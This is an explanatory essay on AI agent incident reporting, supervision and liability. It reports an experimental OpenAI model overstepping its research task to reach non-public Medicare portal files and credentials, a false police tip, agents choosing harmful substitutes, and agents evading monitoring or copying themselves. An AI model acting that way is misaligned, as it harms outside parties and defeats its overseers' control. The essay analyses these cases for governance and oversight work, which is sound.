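On 16 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary advice that covers much smaller events. The advice refers to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

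NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to limit the task or keep people in charge. Examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. A *near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

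A control incident doesn't have to harm anyone or even affect anyone outside the company. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably qualify, even though it never reached an investigator. The threshold for a near miss is therefore very low. If the buying agent tried to open a credit account and failed only because the supplier's website was down, that could count as one.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a fraudster tricks the buying agent into paying a false invoice, the payment counts as instructed under the advice, so it is not primarily a control incident. This distinction helps investigators separate attacks from cases where an agent departs from its instructions on its own, but a company that counted only control incidents would miss one of the most common ways agents lose money.

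Under the reporting practices summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including those that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. After meeting any legal reporting duties, it should voluntarily send information on control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. The report should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage to computer systems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

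Of these rules, only the American agencies' advice calls for reports of near misses in general, and it is voluntary. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. A case in Australia a few months earlier supports this argument.

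### How Australia learned about its Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics but gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

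Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the access | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
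| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the American date of the access, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email, 10 September. The delay was 83 days when both dates are given in the same country's time.

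OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the access, and did so only because it was reviewing old test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It then waited at least 29 days before telling the agency. It emailed an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the agency needed four more days to confirm the problem. A reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of a problem could have shortened only OpenAI's wait before telling the agency.

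The first report was also incomplete. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed login credentials. But its later statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI still says the model did not access individual patients' records. The review also found activity affecting the websites of three other Australian public bodies, though some of that activity involved only public information.

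Services Australia, the victim, also had reasons to keep quiet. Its head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. A briefing for the minister called the breach "low impact" and noted the risk of media attention.

On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected behaviour, none of which covered the Medicare breach. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It has no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify someone outside the company, so the cases that matter most to outsiders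 can take the longest. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better.

Here is what each rule would have required if it had been in force, counting from 12 August:

| Rule | Would it have covered the breach? | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the model was not a high-risk system on the EU market | None |
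| Code of Practice | Doubtful, because the model was internal and the breach may not have been serious enough | 17 August if it applied |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, because there was no death, injury or catastrophic harm | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reasons | None |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Yes, as a control incident | None that is binding |

Even if the Code had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to the AI Office in Brussels, which could not have taken an Australian portal offline. The American agencies advise the company to notify the owner of the affected system, which comes closest to what Services Australia needed. A binding version would need a deadline for that notice, and each public body would need a contact who reads such messages immediately.

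### What incident databases leave out

Databases let people compare a reported incident with others. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, has collected more than a thousand incidents, mostly from news reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor of international news that separates *incidents*, which caused harm, from *hazards*, which plausibly could have.

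These collections can help providers find risks they haven't listed. The provider of a buying agent, for example, could search them for cases where other agents disclosed private information, and add any new ways this happened to its risk register. But the collections contain what journalists found out about, so an email in which a buying agent disclosed private information would probably not appear in either. Eurasia Review also notes that the OECD's monitor is not a full technical record of the failures companies find in private tests.

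Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record that countries could share even if their laws differ. It would include the agent's task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, the evidence, how the behavior was detected and stopped, the effect on outsiders, and the conditions for restarting. It would also separate what the agent did from what researchers think it was trying to do. Regulators could receive confidential technical reports, and the public could receive summaries that don't help attackers.

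But neither this record nor the databases would show how many times agents worked without an incident. Suppose a database contains 40 incidents involving one buying agent and four involving another:

| | Incidents | Tasks completed | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 10,000,000 | 4 |
| Agent B | 4 | 20,000 | 200 |

Agent A has ten times as many incidents in the database as Agent B, but Agent B has 50 times as many per task. Companies usually keep the number of tasks secret. OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual cases and don't show how often such behaviour happens. Without the number of tasks, a regulator also can't tell whether a rise in incidents means that agents are getting worse, more companies are using them, or people have become better at reporting.

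A regulator could fix this fairly cheaply by requiring each provider to report every quarter how many tasks its agents completed, broken down by model version and main permissions. Providers already have most of these numbers because they use them to bill customers. The numbers would reveal nothing about any customer's emails, but competitors would like to see them, so the regulator might have to keep some confidential.

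### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the TWA crew.

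The near miss had already revealed the danger, but there was no way to warn other airlines. In 1976, the American aviation regulator and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and other staff send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details, looks for patterns and issues warnings.

NASA has no power to fine anyone, and the regulator that does has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will normally waive the penalty, provided the pilot has no other recent violations. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year.

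A similar system for AI agents could accept reports from engineers at AI companies and from office managers who deploy agents. It would weaken the incentive Reed and colleagues describe to avoid looking for problems, because the findings would no longer serve mainly as evidence for a fine. NIST could be a suitable recipient, since it sets standards and, like NASA, doesn't punish companies. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so foreign companies might hesitate to send it details of their weaknesses.

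But several features of aviation would not carry over:

- **The witness:** a pilot usually knows that something went wrong and has a strong personal interest in preventing a repeat. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the false police tip for 72 days.
- **Anonymity:** there are many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train the most capable models. Removing the company's name from a report about 1,200 cooperating agents would not hide which company it was.
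- **Immunity:** waiving a pilot's penalty costs the public little. If a large company could avoid fines by reporting quickly, it might find this cheaper than preventing the incidents.
- **Stability:** airliners stay in service for decades, so a lesson about one remains useful. A lesson about a particular model may be out of date within months, although a lesson about permissions, such as not combining a mailbox with freedom to write to outsiders, should last longer.

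Reports to NASA's system are voluntary, so they don't show how often each problem occurs either. Aviation regulators can get the number of flights from other records, but nobody keeps comparable public records for agents.

### Supervising agents while they work

Even good reporting may be too slow. Suppose 500 companies each place 2,000 orders a year through the buying agent, about 2,740 orders a day in total, and one order in 10,000 discloses something private. There would be about 23 disclosures in the 83 days that OpenAI took to tell Services Australia, and about four in 15 days.

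Reed and colleagues argue that regulators' usual practice of reviewing a company's own account after the event no longer controls risk well when agents act autonomously. Reviewers need complete information and the expertise to understand it, but with agents they often have neither, so the review can become a formality. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop were also concerned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

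Reed and colleagues therefore want supervisors to observe agents while they operate. Human reviewers would have real-time access to logs, test results and system documents, and clear procedures for reporting serious problems. They might also have the power to suspend an agent. Since people can't read so many logs, software would do most of the supervising. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, recommended that the authority develop AI agents to do this. A supervising agent could notice patterns across companies, such as many banks' agents changing their behaviour on the same day because of an update to a shared model.

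This would help with detection, the step that failed for longest in the Medicare case, where nobody at OpenAI noticed the access for weeks. It would also let a regulator compare events that look trivial to each company. But automatic supervision produces false alarms. Suppose a supervisor watches ten million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. If its software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 100 people working full time. If the regulator suspended agents automatically instead, it would stop thousands of harmless tasks to prevent nine harmful actions. It could restrict live supervision to powerful permissions such as large payments, but it would miss the email about the operation.

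According to Eurasia Review, smaller organisations will probably struggle to afford even protected logs and independent evaluations. A live connection to a regulator would cost more and might leave only the largest companies in the market. Shared templates and testing facilities would reduce these costs, and a regulator could exempt agents permitted to take only harmless actions.

**Privacy.** If an agent has access to a mailbox, its logs include the emails. To discover that the agent had revealed an employee's surgery, the regulator would have to process information about the surgery and everyone else's emails. A central collection of such logs would also attract attackers. The deployer could instead keep the logs and run software that sends the regulator only alerts, but this works best for problems the software can already recognise.

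Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide. They add that the AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could delay intervention. Reed and colleagues accept that regulators may lack the expertise and suggest that the law might require major AI providers to do the analysis, since their staff understand the systems best. That would make the companies partly responsible for supervising their own products. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded Reed and colleagues' research, though they take responsibility for its conclusions.

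A supervising agent can also fail in the same way as the agent it watches if both run on the same model, as in Project Vend. A regulator would need a supervisor built on a different model, with logs that the supervised agent can't alter. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that training may lead agents to evade monitoring.

Live supervision therefore makes most sense where companies already send regulators detailed data and mistakes spread quickly, as in finance. For an agent that buys office supplies, it would be cheaper to require the provider to watch for unusual behaviour across all its customers and pause the agent if necessary.

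### When the first event can't be undone

Incident reporting uses one event to prevent the next. If the buying agent would disclose 23 people's private information and the provider corrects it after the third disclosure, the correction protects the other 20 people but not the first three.

If an agent helps to release a dangerous virus, or copies itself to computers that nobody can find, there may be no later cases to prevent. Faster reporting might limit the damage, but revising the list afterwards would help only if people could still act on it. Some disasters, like the one in Virginia, follow near misses that can serve as a warning. But regulators can't count on one, and a series of near misses can also persuade people that the safeguards work.

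Live supervision helps only if it can stop the action in time. An agent can send an email in less than a second, so a supervisor that raises the alarm a minute later records the harm but doesn't prevent it. If an action's worst result would be both severe and permanent, a regulator has to decide before release whether the agent should be allowed to take it at all, rather than wait for the first incident to justify a restriction.

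## Who should pay for a harm that nobody foresaw?

Reporting an agent's first accident may protect later victims, but the first victim bears the loss unless the law makes someone else pay. The victim would usually sue for negligence, and would have to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused a kind of harm a reasonable person could have foreseen. Judges were arguing about how exact that foresight must be long before AI agents existed.

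### Burning oil and a paraffin lamp

In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Hot metal set fire to floating cotton waste, which ignited the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf. The wharf's owners sued the company that had chartered the ship. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, decided that the company did not have to pay for the fire because, on the evidence, nobody could reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, even though it was foreseeable that oil would foul the wharf.

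*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) had the opposite outcome. Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole covered by a tent and surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went to explore. A lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell in and was severely burned. The explosion was unexpected, but the House of Lords held that he could claim compensation because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

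So a negligence claim can fail because nobody listed the class of harm, but it usually won't fail just because nobody listed the path that led to the harm. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines an agent that controls a home's appliances and starts a fire by turning on the electric stove while the resident is asleep. Suppose the agent did this because the boiler had failed and the flat was getting cold. Few people would have listed the stove as a substitute heater, but unattended stoves are a familiar cause of fires, so a court could treat the stove like the lamp.

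The result depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a lid into a vat of molten chemicals. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted because of a reaction that nobody then knew about, and burned another worker. Burns from a splash were foreseeable, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and refused compensation. Abungu expects similar disputes over agents, with injured people describing the risk in general terms and developers describing the exact chain of events.

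A risk that someone dismissed as unlikely is harder to excuse. Owners of ships damaged in the Sydney fire brought their own case with different evidence, and in 1966 the Privy Council decided that the engineer of the leaking ship should have recognised a small risk of fire. Stopping the leak would have cost nothing, so ignoring even a small risk was careless.

### What would a careful company have done?

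An injured person also has to show what the defendant should have done differently. Reed and colleagues cite a 2020 article about people who use AI, in which Andrew Selbst argues that many and perhaps most AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent or explainable. An office manager who uses a buying agent knows that some of its next 2,000 orders may go wrong, but not which ones, so it is hard to say when she should have stepped in.

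Comparing the agent to an employee doesn't fill this gap. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence even if the employer was careful, but a court must first find the employee negligent. A court can't find software negligent, because software has no legal duty of care to breach.

Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, respond with systems theory, the approach behind the hazard analysis method STPA. According to Reed and colleagues' summary, one of Fraser and Suzor's conditions is that whoever is responsible must have had knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. From a systems perspective, the useful knowledge is that the stove can be on with nobody watching. A provider can know this without predicting the broken boiler, and can control the danger with a switch that cuts the power. The manager can't redesign the product, so the claim against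 the provider is stronger.

Abungu reaches a similar result by a different argument. He says that developers should not escape liability by pointing to an agent's unpredictability, because they choose to make agents opaque and unpredictable when they put performance ahead of interpretability. In some American states, whether the defendant owed a duty of care at all depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. Abungu wants courts in those states to accept as a general rule that agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. The injured person would still have to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness had a close enough causal link to the injury.

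His claim about choice is only partly convincing, because nobody knows how to build an equally capable agent whose reasoning people can fully follow. But a developer does choose whether the agent can operate a stove. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure instead, which would require developers to track where the parts of their systems came from.

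An injured person must find evidence and pay lawyers even if the rule on foreseeability is generous to them. In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser favours using existing law until better regulation arrives, but regrets that individuals must bear the cost and stress of suing.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability applies whether or not anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones.

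The new Directive expressly counts software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), this includes software that customers use over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed a similar change in October 2026. The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government won't decide whether to legislate until after that.

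A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability to keep learning after release, as well as the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The resident must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules help:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective.
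- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, which might describe an agent that heats a flat with the stove.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the resident may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The provider can try to rebut each presumption. But if the defect arose after release from software under the provider's control, the provider can't avoid liability merely by showing that the agent was safe on the day of release. This rule matters for drift, and Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) applies it to defects that an AI system develops by learning.

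The Directive also helps when several companies each know part of the problem. The resident can claim the full amount from the agent's provider even if the defect lies in another company's language model, and can also sue that company. Germany's new law goes further by letting courts order suppliers and regulators to disclose evidence even when nobody is suing them, though suppliers and regulators can refuse to reveal trade secrets (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026).

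### When the defect was undiscoverable

A manufacturer can still avoid paying under the development risk defence if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence depends on what could be known at release and during any later period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a provider that keeps updating an agent also has to keep up with research.

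A gap in the provider's own risk register is not enough. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the older version of the defence as referring to the most advanced knowledge available, whatever was usual in the industry, provided that the knowledge was accessible. The cost of an unlisted risk therefore falls as follows:

| Why the defect was not on the provider's list | Who pays with the defence | Who pays without it |
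|---|---|---|
| The provider did not look | The provider | The provider |
| The provider looked, but missed what other experts could have discovered | The provider | The provider |
| Nobody could have discovered it | The injured person | The provider |

The provider has to prove that it belongs in the last row, so it loses if the evidence is unclear. But it can benefit from another company's secrecy. If that company has seen its own agents use stoves as heaters and told nobody, its knowledge may not count as accessible.

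Courts will also have to decide how narrowly to define the undiscoverable defect. In a 2009 case about airbags that had gone off without a crash, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether the general hazard in the design was recognisable, not whether anyone could have found the particular fault. Under that approach, the defence would rarely protect the provider of an agent that finds a harmful substitute for something missing, because researchers described this behaviour in early 2025. Eversheds Sutherland describes the test as specific to the product and the defect, which would let providers use the defence more often.

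Mondaq's *Navigating the evolving product liability landscape* notes that nobody yet knows how the defence will interact with the new presumptions. Both could apply in the same case. A court could presume that the agent was defective, and the provider could then prove that nobody could have known of the defect.

### A different answer in Helsinki and Munich

Each EU country has to write the Directive into its own law and may exclude the defence under certain conditions. It can keep an existing exclusion, or introduce one for specific categories of product if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed national choices in the summer:

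| Country | Is the defence available? | Stage of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | No | Draft in summer 2026 |
| Germany | Yes, except for genetic engineering products | Published in October 2026 |
| Hungary | Yes, with limits for medicines | Adopted in December 2025 |
| Czech Republic, Denmark, Netherlands, Sweden | Yes | Drafts in summer 2026 |

The German and Hungarian exceptions don't apply to AI agents, and neither survey mentions a country that has excluded the defence for AI. If nobody could have discovered the defect, a resident burned in Helsinki could therefore receive compensation while one in Munich received nothing for the same accident.

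Many countries were also late. Reed Smith lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having put the directive into national law by August. Germany followed in October. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). People generally can't sue a private company under a directive until their country has put it into national law, so some may have to rely on the old rules until then.

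### Losses that the Directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. The burned resident could claim for treatment and a ruined sofa. But the company that the buying agent committed to three years of paper could not claim, and neither could the online shop whose coding agent invented postcodes. The employee whose operation the agent disclosed would have to show a medically recognised psychological injury or claim under data protection law instead.

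Contracts and fault-based law remain the main routes to compensation for such losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). Italy has acted alone, with a decree in force since 30 September that gives people harmed by AI access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation (Mondaq, *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, 2026).

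### Does liability reward a search for unlisted risks?

Suppose a provider can pay a second team €100,000 to look for hazards, which would prevent injuries costing €400,000 on average. Under strict liability, the provider would otherwise have to pay for those injuries, so the search saves it €300,000 on average. Under negligence, the search might save it nothing if courts don't consider a second team part of reasonable care. The team's findings could also be used against the provider. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that those best placed to help foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to do so.

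The development risk defence, which protects providers from liability for undiscoverable defects, weakens their incentive to prevent harm. They still have reason to look for discoverable defects, but less reason to fund research that would make new kinds discoverable. Without the defence, they also have a reason to limit an agent's permissions or release it slowly, which can prevent harms that no search would reveal. However, some useful agents will then be more expensive or never reach the market.

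These incentives depend on the provider being able to pay. The economist Steven Shavell modelled a company that spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident causing harm h. If it has to pay for all the harm, it minimises

x + p(x)h

and keeps spending until another euro on care reduces the expected harm by exactly one euro, or −p′(x)h = 1. If its assets y are smaller than h, it can lose only y, so it stops earlier, when −p′(x)y = 1. Here is an example with invented figures for an accident that would cause €100 million of harm:

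| Spending on care | Chance of the accident | Expected total cost if the company can pay everything | Expected total cost if it can lose only €10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 5% | €5 million | €0.5 million |
| €0.3 million | 3% | €3.3 million | €0.6 million |
| €1 million | 1% | €2 million | €1.1 million |
| €3 million | 0.5% | €3.5 million | €3.05 million |

The company that can pay for all the harm spends €1 million on care. The smaller company does best by spending nothing, although an accident would bankrupt it and leave €90 million of harm uncompensated.

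In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, Kovač (2021) considers harm from AI that develops in ways its designers did not intend. If the companies behind it can't pay for the harm, liability neither deters carelessness nor compensates victims, so he argues that the main question is how to set efficient safety rules before release. He also opposes making AI systems legal persons. An agent that was liable for its own actions but owned nothing would create the same problem, because it could not pay any compensation.

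Kovač's argument is strong for a five-person firm whose agent controls thousands of stoves, and for disasters too large for any company to pay for. It is weaker for a burnt flat, which a big AI company could easily pay for. Regulators also often know less about a product than its maker does. Shavell therefore treated the choice between regulation and liability as a trade-off, in which a company's inability to pay favours regulation and its better knowledge favours liability. When nobody has identified the risk, the maker has less of a knowledge advantage, but the regulator still can't write a rule against that hazard. Regulators can instead require safeguards that don't depend on a list of known hazards, such as an automatic cut-off for the stove.

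A regulator could also require each provider to pay into a compensation fund before releasing an agent. The right amount is hard to set, but the agent's permissions could provide a rough guide, since an agent that controls stoves can cause more injuries than one that only plays music.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can pay for harm when a small provider lacks the money. An insurer doesn't need to know every way a fire can start if it knows how often fires happen and what they cost, but a new agent has no claims history. Faults that affect every copy of an agent at once are even harder to insure.

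Suppose an insurer covers 500 companies that use the same agent, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of a €1 million loss. Expected claims are €500,000 a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will face five or more in a year less than once every 5,000 years. But if all copies of the agent fail together, the insurer pays €500 million about once every 1,000 years and nothing in the others. Expected claims are the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to cover them when the copies fail together.

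Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. These clauses could apply to agents built on language models. The Financial Times had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking American regulators to let them offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them then. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake.

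Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, has offered cover from Lloyd's of London insurers since 2025 for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, whatever the cause. The policy may not cover a flaw that was already present at that assessment, such as an agent's tendency to use the stove as a heater. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. Such an insurer can act as a private regulator by charging less for an agent with fewer permissions. Its audits can also miss risks that nobody has listed, but it has its own money at stake if they do.

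Kovač, citing Shavell, notes that insurance can also make a company less careful when insurers can't monitor its precautions well. A policy that makes the company pay the first part of each claim preserves some incentive to take care.

Insurance helps injured people only if the provider has a policy that covers the accident. This is true even under Italy's decree, which lets them claim directly from a liability insurer. A government could require insurance for agents with dangerous permissions, as many countries do for cars. If no insurer would cover an agent at an affordable price, the requirement would keep it off the market, even though insurers might be refusing more because they lack data than because the risk is high.

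Some harms would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts address these by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that the company pays for part of the larger risk while it still has the money. A court would have to estimate how close the smaller accident came to being a catastrophe, and the proposal would not help if no smaller accident came before the disaster.

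The Directive also allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people injured by a defective product whose maker is insolvent or not liable. Such a scheme could pay the resident in Munich if the provider proved that the defect was undiscoverable. Without one, she would have to rely on her own insurance or savings.
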